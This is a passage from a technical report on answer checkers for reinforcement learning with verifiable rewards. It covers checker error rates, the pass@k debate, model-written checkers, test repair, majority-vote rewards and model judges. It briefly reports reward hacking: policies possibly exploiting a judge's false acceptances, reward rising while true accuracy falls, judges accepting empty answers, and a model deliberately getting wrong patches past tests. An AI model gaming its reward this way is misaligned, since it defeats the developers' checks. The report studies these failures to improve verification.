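The choice of checker made little difference on DeepScaleR but a very large difference on the Principia problems. With either of the weaker checkers, the model trained on Principia became worse at AIME problems than before training. Wrong verdicts on complicated answers evidently damaged its ability to solve problems with simple answers.

The small model judge agreed with people on 82.7% of the 168 disputed answers, yet training with it worked less well than training with Math-Verify. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect checker can seriously harm training, but that is too general, since models can tolerate many random checking errors. The model being trained may have learned to write answers that this judge wrongly accepted, but the training scores alone can't confirm this.

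With the large judge, the model trained on the Principia problems scored only 2.2 points higher on the Principia benchmark than the one trained on DeepScaleR, and slightly lower on AIME 2024. Most of the skill therefore carried over from DeepScaleR's problems, which have simpler answers. Extending a checker to cover more kinds of answers seems to help less here than the difficulty of those answers might suggest.

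Developers can also make a complicated answer checkable by turning the problem into a multiple-choice question, but this makes the problem easier. On a set of maths and engineering questions, o3 scored 69.1% with the options and 57.2% without them. In one reported case, another model worked backwards from the options and then failed to find the answer when they were removed.

### How far can resampling go?

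A checker's errors also limit what it can do after training, when a system may draw answers from a model until one passes. Suppose 20% of the model's answers are right, and the checker accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers, 200 are right and 190 of those pass. The other 800 are wrong, and 40 of them pass. The share of accepted answers that are right is

190 / (190 + 40) ≈ 0.83

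Drawing more answers makes it more likely that one will pass, but only 83% of accepted answers are right, so the system can't return a right answer in more than 83% of cases. It returns one in 19% of cases with a single draw, 72% with up to eight draws, and 82% with up to twenty.

False positives are the main cause of this ceiling. Accepting every right answer would raise it by less than one point, but accepting only 1% of wrong answers would raise it to 96%. The ceiling is lower on harder tasks. If only 2% of the model's answers are right, 28% of the answers the original checker accepts are right.

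This calculation applies to selection, which doesn't change the model as training does. The checker in the example has a Youden's index of 0.9, so if its errors are random, training should make right answers more common, which would also raise the ceiling.

Suppose, as a simplification, that after each round the model learns to reproduce exactly the mix of answers that passed. The odds of a right answer start at 1 to 4, and each round multiplies them by 0.95/0.05, or 19. The share of right answers rises from 20% to 83% after one round and 99% after two.

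This improvement depends on the checker making different errors in each round. If the same wrong answers pass every time, the share of passing answers that are correct stays at 83%. This would happen, for example, if the checker lacked a leap-year test for century years. The 83% figure also applies to passing attempts that a developer saves for another model to imitate, so 17% of those examples would be wrong.

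### Does training only bring out what the base model could do?

Even a perfect checker can't reward an answer that the model never gives. To find out what a base model can do, researchers measure its pass@k with a large k. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For p = 0.01 and k = 256, this is 92%. A large k therefore reveals abilities that a single attempt would usually miss.

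Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Suppose a base model solves one problem half the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it always solves the first and never the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 26% to 50%, but with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would still solve only the first.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues compared RLVR-trained models with their base models across several algorithms, model families and kinds of task. The trained models did better on one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model already contains all the correct lines of reasoning, and that RLVR only makes it find them more often, while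 reducing the number of problems it can solve.

### Scoring the reasoning as well

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) objects that pass@k counts right answers reached through bad reasoning. This matters most when k is large. An AIME answer is one of 1,000 whole numbers, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Models don't guess at random, but lucky answers could still raise a base model's pass@k score a lot.

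They therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by the DAPO method, and had an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model check each piece of reasoning several times. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead under the stricter measure at every k up to 1,024.

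The result was less clear on other tests. On MATH-500 and AMC 2023, the base model needed only a few attempts to solve the problems with sound reasoning. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems and answers in varied forms, training did not improve results. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because DAPO trained only on maths problems with whole-number answers. If so, this is another limit on how far the gains extend.

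They also explain why a checker that looks only at answers can improve reasoning. The final answer is an imperfect check on the reasoning, so the mathematics is the same as for a checker with random errors. Youden's index is here the chance that sound reasoning leads to a right answer minus the chance that unsound reasoning does. As long as the difference is positive, training makes sound reasoning more common. But when the team repeated the DAPO training, reasoning improved slowly. After 180 steps, nearly all answers to the easier training problems were right, but a substantial share of those right answers still had flawed reasoning.

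This answers only part of Yue and colleagues' argument. The calculation describes how training makes sound reasoning more frequent, but the base model may already have been capable of it. The measured gap is stronger evidence, but it relies on a small model to assess long mathematical arguments. The researchers checked some of those assessments by hand, mainly on the hardest problems.

### Why pass@k can fall while a model learns

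A falling pass@k can also hide new abilities. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the MATH training problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, the model's average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

One proposed explanation for the fall in pass@256 is continued training on problems the model can already solve. If one of eight rollouts is right, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which puts pass@256 at almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem can make the model's answers less varied without improving pass@256.

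During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. When the researchers updated the model only on problems with no successful rollout, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. GRPO provides no learning signal on such problems, so this method has to penalise wrong answers directly.

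The base model may have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Some of the apparent gains and losses could therefore be due to luck.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer a way to reconcile the conflicting results. They trained a small network to recognise images, with some classes much more common than others, and then trained it further with GRPO. Further training on the common classes reduced the range of images it could classify within k attempts. Further training on the rare classes increased the range at first, but then the network began to forget the common classes and the range shrank again.

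They report a similar trade-off in language models. Training on hard problems did the most to expand the range of problems a model could solve, but long training on them could make it forget how to solve easier ones. This could explain why researchers find new abilities on unfamiliar puzzles, where the model has little to forget, and a decline in mathematics, where the base model is already strong. The image experiment is only a loose analogy, because a classifier can guess the right class by chance, while a language model may never find a long solution that way.

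### Can sharper skills add up to a new one?

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues, much as Yue and colleagues do, that without some outside source of exploration, ordinary RLVR can only use, preserve or lose abilities the base model already has. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes the same limit for standard training but argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can overcome it.

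*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes how practice on problems a model can already solve could help it solve others that it can't. A long solution succeeds only if every step does, so small error rates at each step compound. If a solution has 20 independent steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, it completes the whole solution about once in 1,250 attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises the rate to 95% per step, the model completes it 36% of the time, without having learned any new kind of step.

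On this account, the two sides disagree partly about what counts as new. An ability that appears once in 1,250 attempts is present in the base model by Yue and colleagues' standard, but it is of little use to anyone who can't make that many attempts or can't tell which one succeeded.

Evidence from newer models is mixed. With 32 attempts per problem on the AIME exams of 2024 to 2026, Yin and colleagues' Qwen3-4B-Base solved 30 of the 90 problems before training on maths with a checker and 35 after. But on the 2026 exam alone, which took place after Qwen released the base model, it solved 11 of 30 before training and 9 after, a difference that could easily be chance.

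Longer training may also matter. Wen and colleagues cite two studies from 2025. *ProRL* found that prolonged training produced new patterns of reasoning, although pass@k still fell. *AceReason-Nemotron* reported better pass@k for up to 1,024 attempts. Because RLVR is expensive, most published studies use models with no more than 32 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how far either side's results apply to the largest models.

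## Are checkers written by models as good as those written by people?

If training on more kinds of task makes models better, developers need far more checkers than people can write. Many developers now have language models write them. Running a checker is often easier than solving the task, but writing one can be harder than solving it, because the checker has to accept every valid solution and reject everything else.

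Suppose a program must list ten jobs so that each comes after the jobs it depends on. If no job depends on another, there are 10! = 3,628,800 right answers. The checker has to accept all of them, even though someone solving the task needs only one. A checker that compared the output with one stored answer would reject the other 3,628,799. A better checker tests whether each job appears exactly once and after the jobs it depends on. This rule comes directly from the problem statement. "Remove the office items from my order" is harder to turn into a rule, because the instruction doesn't say what counts as an office item.

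### How VerifierBench scores a checker

In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write checkers for 222 tasks from existing benchmarks. In 95 of the tasks, a solver has to call the right functions with the right arguments. In 80, it has to change something in a simulated environment, such as a customer's order, and in 47 it has to fix a fault in a software project. The models received the same instruction and environment as a solver would, but not the benchmark's own checker or the reference solution. They could test their checkers only on solutions they made up.

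The researchers then ran each finished checker on hidden solutions whose correct verdicts they knew:

| Hidden solutions | Number | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions | 222 | Pass |
| Valid solutions with a different presentation | 840 | Pass |
| Valid solutions with a different method | 504 | Pass |
| Unfinished, incomplete or subtly wrong attempts | 2,629 | Fail |
| Attempts to trick the checker | 798 | Fail |

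For each task, they calculated the percentage of valid solutions that the checker accepted and the percentage of invalid ones that it rejected, counting a crash or time-out as a wrong verdict. They averaged each percentage over the tasks, added the two averages and subtracted 100. If the checker always returns a verdict, the result is Youden's index multiplied by 100. A perfect checker scores 100, and one that rejects everything scores 0 + 100 − 100 = 0.

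These are the results for six of the models, including the highest and lowest figures in each column:

| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 56.5% | 96.3% | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 79.2% | 44.8 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

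Every model was better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. On average, the checkers accepted 79.2% of valid solutions to the function-calling tasks, but only 40.2% of valid software fixes and 27.7% of valid solutions in the simulated environments. A checker can also look secure just because it is too strict. On the simulated environments, GPT-5.6-sol's checkers accepted none of the attempts to trick them, but they accepted only 23.0% of the valid solutions.

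The software that runs the model and gives it tools also affects the score. Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score, 66.2, in Anthropic's Claude Code, while GPT-5.6-sol fell from 52.9 to 26.2 in OpenAI's Codex. Each score comes from a single set of generated checkers, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

### Why a checker rejected nine valid solutions

In one task, a customer has ordered a mechanical keyboard, headphones, an office chair, a cycling helmet and hiking boots. The customer wants to remove the three office items and keep the rest. If the shop can't cancel part of an order, the customer wants the whole order sent to an address in New York.

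GPT-6-astra wrote a checker that identified office items by looking for words such as "laptop", "keyboard", "chair" and "headset" in their names, but the list left out "headphones". The checker therefore counted two office items where it required three, treated the order as the wrong one, and rejected all nine valid solutions without running any of them. The model had not seen a correct solution pass before it submitted the checker, and it acknowledged this in its final response.

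Successful self-tests can miss such mistakes too. For a fault in Django, GPT-6-astra wrote a checker that rejected any patch that changed a file named `__init__.py`, apparently to protect the tests from tampering. But the reference fix changes an ordinary source file with that name, so the checker would reject it. The checker had passed the model's own test, which used a correct patch to a different file. A second checker by the same model protected only the test files. It accepted all four valid patches and rejected all ten invalid ones, so the broader ban was unnecessary in these cases.

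Yin and colleagues traced the errors of 16 checkers to their enforcing requirements that the tasks didn't contain. For eight of them, the self-tests used only solutions that met the unnecessary requirement. For the other eight, no correct solution had passed in testing. The researchers chose these cases to explain failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each problem is.

Some checkers were too lenient instead. One task was to change the location in a user's profile. Claude Opus 4.8's checker looked at the new location but didn't properly check that the name and email address had stayed the same, and it accepted 12 of 18 invalid solutions.

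### Discarding checkers that reject everything

Most wrongly rejected solutions came from checkers that rejected every hidden solution to their task. Such checkers produced between 87.9% and 96.0% of the false rejections in the records the researchers analysed for nine models.

These checkers do less harm in training than their scores suggest, because a task on which every rollout fails is wasted but teaches the policy nothing wrong. They are also easy to detect if the developer has one correct solution to the task and runs the checker on it.

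One batch of 222 checkers written by GPT-6-astra scored 59.0 overall, and 75 of them rejected everything. Discarding those 75 would raise the score to about 89, because the other 147 would accept an average of about 97% of valid solutions and reject 92% of invalid ones. But the developer would lose a third of the tasks, perhaps the ones that are hardest to specify. The remaining checkers would also accept about 11% of the attempts to trick them, because testing a checker with a correct solution can't reveal that weakness.

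### Errors in the benchmarks' own checkers

*VerifierBench* started with 267 tasks. The researchers audited the checkers that came with them by comparing their verdicts with the intended ones, repeating runs, and applying mutation testing to the checkers. They excluded 45 tasks (17%) because of faults in the original materials.

One mistake, counting skipped tests as passed, accounts for 35 of these. It was in the software that read test results for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The researchers removed the other two Terminal-Bench tasks as well, one because its checker treated a browser crash as success and one because its verdicts changed between runs. They removed only eight of the 230 tasks from other benchmarks (3.5%). Five had answer keys that conflicted with the rules on default arguments, and three had faults in how the software read or scored test reports.

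The researchers kept only tasks on which the existing checkers agree with every intended verdict, so those checkers would score 100 on the remaining 222. The best model's 62.1 therefore can't be compared with a human score. The comparison would also be unfair because benchmark authors usually have a reference solution, and the models didn't have one.

### Repairing weak tests

A reference solution is useful for catching bad tests. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, write extra tests for 11 SWE-bench Verified tasks, eight of which had accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix. Each new test was supposed to reject such a patch. In the main run, Rajan first tried every new test on the reference fix. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the reference fix, so they would have denied the reward to a correct patch. Rajan examined six of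 the faulty tests and found a simple bug in each, such as a wrong import path or a condition that reversed the documented behaviour.

Running the tests on the reference fix removed these errors, but it didn't show whether the remaining tests rejected the wrong patches. Rajan had a language model judge that, then checked its verdicts by running the tests. In the three runs that screened tests against the reference fix, this settled 42 of the judge's claims that a test rejected a wrong patch. Of those claims, 26 were right, and in the other 16 the test passed on both the wrong patch and the reference fix.

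In a run without the reference check, the judge marked seven of the eight tasks as fixed, but only one was. With the check, it marked five as fixed, but only two were. The second result is hard to interpret because a file mix-up gave the test writer the wrong version of almost every patch it was meant to block.

Rajan's later pipeline kept a test only if it passed on the reference fix and failed on the wrong patch. It produced such tests for most of the wrong fixes found in SWE-smith and all of those found in Open-SWE-Traces. A test that meets both conditions can still reject a correct patch that behaves differently from the reference. On eight DeepSWE tasks, the new tests rejected 31 of 437 patches that had passed the original tests. Models had confirmed 12 of the 31 as wrong, but nobody had reviewed the other 19.

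### Tests for programming contests

Contest sites publish problems and submissions but usually keep their tests secret. CodeContests, a popular training collection, created more tests by randomly altering existing inputs. The new inputs often broke the problem's rules, for example by including a cycle in a graph that wasn't supposed to have one.

*CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaced these tests with ones made by a group of language-model agents. One agent writes a program that generates inputs, including large and awkward ones. Another writes a validator, a program that checks whether an input obeys the problem's rules, and the first agent corrects any violations. A known correct solution then produces the expected outputs. Another agent writes checkers for problems with many right answers, such as the job-ordering task.

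Only 67.1% of the original collection's generated tests passed the validators. Wang and colleagues also ran both sets of tests on 1.72 million contest submissions already labelled right or wrong. On more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems, the original tests accepted at most 10% of the right submissions. The new tests almost doubled the number of problems on which at least 90% of right submissions passed and at least 90% of wrong ones failed.

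The effect on training was much smaller. The team trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with each set of tests on the same problems and compared the results on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark:

| Problems | Old tests | New tests |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95.8% | 96.5% |
| Medium | 78.6% | 81.2% |
| Hard | 32.9% | 34.0% |

One possible reason is that the worst of the old tests rejected nearly every answer, so they wasted problems but taught the model little that was wrong. The comparison also somewhat favours the new tests, because the team selected problems on which those tests had worked well.

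Both sets of tests in this experiment were machine-made. Human-written tests probably affected it only through the labels on the submissions, which would normally come from the contest sites' own tests. The results therefore show how closely the new tests agree with the official verdicts, but can't show that they are better than the official tests. Professional problem setters also make mistakes. Wang and colleagues mention a faulty test in the 2007 final of the International Collegiate Programming Contest.

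Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, relied more directly on human submissions. They wanted to reward fast programs, but the original tests took an average of 0.088 seconds, too short to compare speeds reliably. A language model wrote ten input generators for each problem, and they drew 15 candidate tests from each generator. They kept a test only if people's solutions agreed on the output. They also dropped problems with few correct solutions or with many wrong solutions that still passed, leaving 2,723 of 12,275 problems.

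The new tests made speed measurable on 48.2% of problems, up from at most 3.8%. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with speed rewards wrote programs that were correct and at least as fast as the median human solution 50.4% of the time, compared with 30.7% after ordinary training. Changes to the reward and the training method also contributed to the gain, so it doesn't measure the quality of the tests alone. Requiring agreement can keep a test on which every human solution makes the same mistake, and it can remove a sound test that has several right outputs.

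More elaborate test generation doesn't always lead to better training. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, trained Qwen3-32B on about 3,300 problems with different machine-made test suites. The model scored 65.75% on LiveCodeBench after training with tests written directly by a model, and 65.41% with the CodeContests+ tests. With the team's own suite, it scored 67.84% using the usual reward and 68.39% using a reward that gave partial credit for passing some of the tests.

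To build that suite, the team had a model write nearly correct programs and then look for inputs that made them fail. This fits the earlier result on HumanEval, where tests chosen to reject models' actual mistakes were the most useful. But the suites differ by only a few points, and none of them was written by people.

### Puzzles, theorems and simulated websites

Models can also write a whole task along with its checker. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100 topics, such as "graph coloring" and "time scheduling". For each topic, it wrote eight programs that generate puzzles and check answers. The same model then reviewed the programs and tried the puzzles. The team kept an environment only if the model approved it and solved fewer puzzles at higher difficulty levels, which left 418.

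Training on tasks with checkers written by Claude raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 65.9% to 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and from 82.3% to 91.4% on GSM8K. A model trained on SynLogic, which has 35 hand-curated tasks, scored 66.5% on BIG-Bench Hard. The comparison doesn't show that Claude's checkers were better than people's, because the tasks differed too. He and colleagues also took SynLogic's score from its own paper, and they say the answer extractor used there lowered the scores of comparable models.

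Another of their experiments compared three ways for a model to supply the reward. Training with model-written checkers gave a score of 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 74.9% for using code to compute an answer key and 68.8% for having the model work out the answers in words. Running code evidently mattered more than whether the program checked a solution or calculated one. On a harder version of the benchmark, though, the three methods scored within 0.4 points of each other.

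ReSyn's advantage may come largely from the variety of its environments. With about 16,000 puzzles in total, 400 environments led to a score of 75.2%, compared with 69.9% for 100 environments and 71.2% for 25. A person could write any one of these checkers, but writing 400 would take a long time.

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* has the best human audit of checkers among the projects here. The researchers removed one condition at a time from 6,748 theorems, which gave 18,262 statements that might be false. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote checkers for 12,376 of these, and further filtering left 4,707. One author then judged 177 of the trained models' outputs, and found 99 of the 101 accepted counterexamples valid and 74 of the 76 rejected ones invalid. The author traced none of the four disagreements to a faulty checker.

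This is encouraging, but the audit covers only the better checkers. It used problems from the test set, which the researchers drew from the 2,389 statements for which Gemini had found a counterexample that passed the checker. The other 2,318 statements had no such confirmation, and they made up two thirds of the problems used for reinforcement learning.

A task without a known solution may also be impossible. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 500 simulated websites for *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* and found that only 48.6% of the websites' tasks could be completed. Some websites had broken links, and others lacked a button or form that the task needed. After automatic checks and repairs, the share rose to 94.8%. The repair process looks for a sequence of actions that completes each task, so it can show that the checker accepts at least one solution, but not that the checker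 rejects wrong ones.

*UI-Mate* tested each generated checker on a plausible failure, made by altering a successful result, and on a different valid result. The checker should reject the first and accept the second. If it got either wrong, *UI-Mate* repaired the task and reran the tests. Yin and colleagues recommend something similar. However, the tests' value depends on whether the model produces the right alternatives, and a model that left out headphones when writing a checker could also leave them out when testing it.

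### What people still supplied

People contributed to all of these projects, mostly through material that existed before the models began work:

| Model-written part | What people supplied | Condition for keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Repair tests for software tasks | Problem reports, reference fixes, existing tests | Reference fix passes and wrong patch fails |
| Contest tests in CodeContests+ | Problems, labelled submissions, a library for writing tests | Inputs obey the problem's rules |
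| Speed tests | Problems and contest submissions | Human solutions agree on the output |
| Tests aimed at faulty programs | Problems and reference solutions | Reference solution passes and a faulty program fails |
| ReSyn puzzles | Some of the topics, a code template, review criteria | A model approves, and higher levels are harder |
| Counterexample checkers | The method of altering theorems, an audit of 177 verdicts | A model's filter approves, with a confirmed counterexample for about half |
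| Computer-use checkers | Real files, some tasks from real users | Correct verdicts on right and wrong results |
| Simulated websites | Categories of fault and fixed checks | A sequence of actions completes the task |

The amount of human work is seldom recorded, but it was for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. In a later audit, OpenAI still found serious flaws in some of those 500.

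Engineers spent 404 hours, or about 50 minutes per task, repairing or retiring 480 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks for its second version, according to Rajan. Rajan then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 tasks from the new version, with one attempt before it saw the tests and one after. It got a wrong patch past the tests on 23 of them, and the pipeline produced a test that blocked the wrong patch in all 23 cases.

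By comparison, the repair experiment with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $3.60 in model fees for the run that checked tests against the reference fix. The price difference is large, but that run repaired only two tasks and relied on reference fixes that programmers had already written.

### Comparisons that change only the author

None of these studies has people and models write checkers for the same tasks and then compares the results of training with them. *VerifierBench* uses the existing checkers to define the right verdicts, and the contest studies compare one machine-made test suite with another. ReSyn and SynLogic differ in their tasks as well as in who wrote their checkers. Zhang's experiment with MBPP kept the tasks the same but compared about three original tests per problem with about a hundred generated ones, so the number of tests changed as well as who wrote them.

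A fair experiment would give people and models the same reference solutions and allow them the same number of tests. It would then train copies of one model with each set of checkers and score them with a third set that neither group wrote. The comparison should include cost, because a developer with a fixed budget might get a few dozen checkers from experts or thousands from a model. The model-written set could lead to better results by providing more tasks to train on, even if each of its checkers were somewhat worse.

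## Can training do without a human-written checker?

A model that writes a checker usually works from material that people supplied, such as a reference fix or labelled contest submissions. Some training methods replace part of this material too, using a model's own output in place of the answer key, the comparison program or both. If training then works equally well, the human-written part was contributing little.

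| Substitute | Source of the reward | What people often still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreement with the policy's most common answer | Questions, answer extractor |
| Model judge | Another model's verdict | Questions, usually an answer key |
| Probability reward | The policy's probability of writing the reference answer | Questions, reference answers |
| Rubric | A judge's verdicts on a list of criteria | The criteria, or reference answers from which a model writes them |

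### The most common answer as the key

Suppose eight rollouts on the divisor task end in 24, 24, 24, 18, 18, 20, 12 and 30. A short program counts the answers and uses the most common one, 24, as the answer key. The three rollouts that match it get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. GRPO then works as usual, although nobody has confirmed that 24 is right.

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to benchmark questions without using the reference answers. For each question, they sampled 64 responses to find the most common answer, then trained the policy on 32 of them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but its score fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Llama 3.1 8B gained less, rising from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME and from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500.

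The policy can become better than its original majority vote. On AMC problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on single attempts ended more than 20 points above its initial majority-vote score. The program recounts the votes throughout training, so the answer keys can improve along with the policy.

Some of the gain probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, against a limit of 3,072. After training, it solved 71.2% of the easiest problems, using an average of 624 tokens. It had presumably been losing points because its responses rambled or didn't state an answer. The Qwen2.5-Math models also improve on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards, so they are a poor test of whether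 answer keys matter.

### Wrong keys and right rewards

When Zuo and colleagues began training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the keys were right, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose the rollouts on the divisor task end in 18, 18, 12, 16, 20, 30, 36 and 40. The key becomes 18, the most common answer, which is wrong. The checker wrongly rewards two rollouts but correctly rejects the other six, so 75% of the rewards are right. When wrong answers vary more, fewer of them match the wrong key. On AIME, the untrained model's most common answer made up only 16.6% of its answers.

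The 92% makes the rewards look more useful than they are. In the example, both rollouts with a positive advantage are wrong, and Youden's index is negative, as it is for any question with a wrong answer key. So the improvement must come from questions with correct answer keys, or from habits that help on all questions, such as finishing on time.

### Collapse in longer runs

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems, scoring answers against either the true answer keys or majority votes. At first, majority voting did as well as the true keys or better on three sets of competition problems. Then its reward kept rising while the model's accuracy fell. Of the many settings they tried, even the most stable led to collapse after about 1,000 steps.

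They explain the collapse with a formula. If the policy gives the most common answer with probability p, fully optimising the reward would raise this probability to

p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the current policy. This multiplies the odds of the most common answer by e^(1/β). A real update moves only part of the way. Suppose the policy answers 18 in 40% of rollouts and 24 in 30%, and each round triples the odds of 18. After three rounds, it answers 18 about 95% of the time and 24 less than 3% of the time. A right majority answer would spread in the same way.

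The proof assumes that the most common answer stays the same, and it doesn't describe how training on one question affects others. An experiment by He and colleagues gave similar results, though it rewarded the model's confidence instead of using a majority vote. They trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, and in 22 cases its preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same self-reinforcing process, in which a popular wrong answer earns rewards and gains votes.

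In runs of 600 steps, training remained stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. This effect of set size may explain why Zuo et al. had good results on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. He et al. suggest that training on a small set changes the policy's behaviour on those problems without changing it much on others.

The model also trained on 32 problems chosen because its majority answer to each was wrong. After the first 100 steps, none of the answer keys was right, yet the model still improved on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. It probably learned more general habits, as models do when they are rewarded only for format.

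The results also depend on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within 40 steps, while more than 80% of the rewards stayed correct throughout training for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model previously trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also tended to gain more from training with true keys. A short majority-vote run could therefore help a developer choose a base model before paying for labels. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that no formal framework yet exists for predicting when majority-vote keys are reliable.

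Average scores can hide the damage done by majority-vote training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of three models in which this training made 21.6% of problems unsolvable for the policy and only 0.7% newly solvable, while pass@1 stayed level or rose.

### Model judges

Most model judges still compare the answer with a key. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how much the key helps. They had people label 2,000 responses to questions in mathematics, logic and other subjects as right or wrong, and half were right. Qwen3-32B judged 95.8% of the responses correctly with the key and 78.9% without it. Eleven of the twelve models tested did worse without the key, and the twelfth did no better than guessing with or without it.

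Huang and colleagues used judges in training as part of a hybrid checker. Math-Verify checked each answer first, and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model then judged any that Math-Verify hadn't accepted. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.3% on six maths benchmarks after training with the hybrid, compared with 55.0% with Math-Verify alone. The judge increased training time by 25.7%. On general science questions, where Math-Verify misses more correct answers, the hybrid's advantage was 3.6 points.

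The researchers then fine-tuned the judge, which raised its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 on answers that Math-Verify hadn't accepted. Yet the policy trained with this judge scored only 55.6% at best. After about 450 training steps, the reward rose sharply, but GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy's answers did not, and fell steeply towards the end. Judges have sometimes accepted answers with no content.

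The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but training changed the answers it had to judge. The hybrid's first stage couldn't help, because the judge can still reward an answer that Math-Verify rejects. xVerify, a different judge that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, did better. The average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout training. This is encouraging, though a stronger policy might still find weaknesses in xVerify.

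He and colleagues had a policy judge its own answers without an answer key. The task was Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Around step 200, the judgements became less accurate but then recovered, and the policy kept solving more problems. An instruction-tuned Qwen model improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base version succeeded with only one of two judging prompts. Countdown is an unusually favourable test because checking an answer takes only simple arithmetic, which a one-line program could do perfectly.

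A reward model can also provide a useful training signal without an answer key. Yin and colleagues found that a model trained with one did almost as well on MATH-500 as a model trained with a rule-based checker. But that reward model had learned from human preferences, so people had judged whole responses instead of supplying answers to particular problems.

### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

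A training program can measure how likely the policy is to write the reference answer, without having to decide whether an answer is right. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers*, call their version of this VeriFree. The policy writes its reasoning but stops before giving an answer. The program then inserts the reference answer, calculates the probability that the policy would have written it there, and uses that probability as the reward.

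Suppose that after some reasoning on the divisor task, the policy would write "24" with probability 0.7, "twenty-four" with probability 0.1 and "18" with probability 0.2. A checker that accepts only "24" would return 1 in 70% of attempts and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.7. VeriFree returns 0.7 every time. In general, the average reward after a piece of reasoning is

Σ P(answer given the reasoning) × [1 if the answer equals the key, otherwise 0]

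With exact matching, the average reward is a sum over possible answers, and the only nonzero term is the probability of the answer key. VeriFree uses that probability as the reward, so it has the same average reward as exact matching without the randomness of drawing an answer. It also has exact matching's main weakness, because the probability of a correct answer written differently from the key, such as "twenty-four" instead of "24", doesn't count towards the reward.

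VeriFree also trains the policy to write the reference answer, and gives this training more weight when the reasoning makes that answer likely. If the policy reasons that 360 has 18 divisors, it will probably give the reference answer, 24, a low probability, so the update does little to reinforce writing 24 after that reasoning. Some earlier methods used the same weight whatever the reasoning. Zhou and colleagues suggest that uniform weighting could teach a model to write answers that don't follow from its reasoning.

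They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on about 61,000 questions with short reference answers, and compared VeriFree with a specialised model judge. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the results were similar:

| Model | Before training | With the judge | With VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
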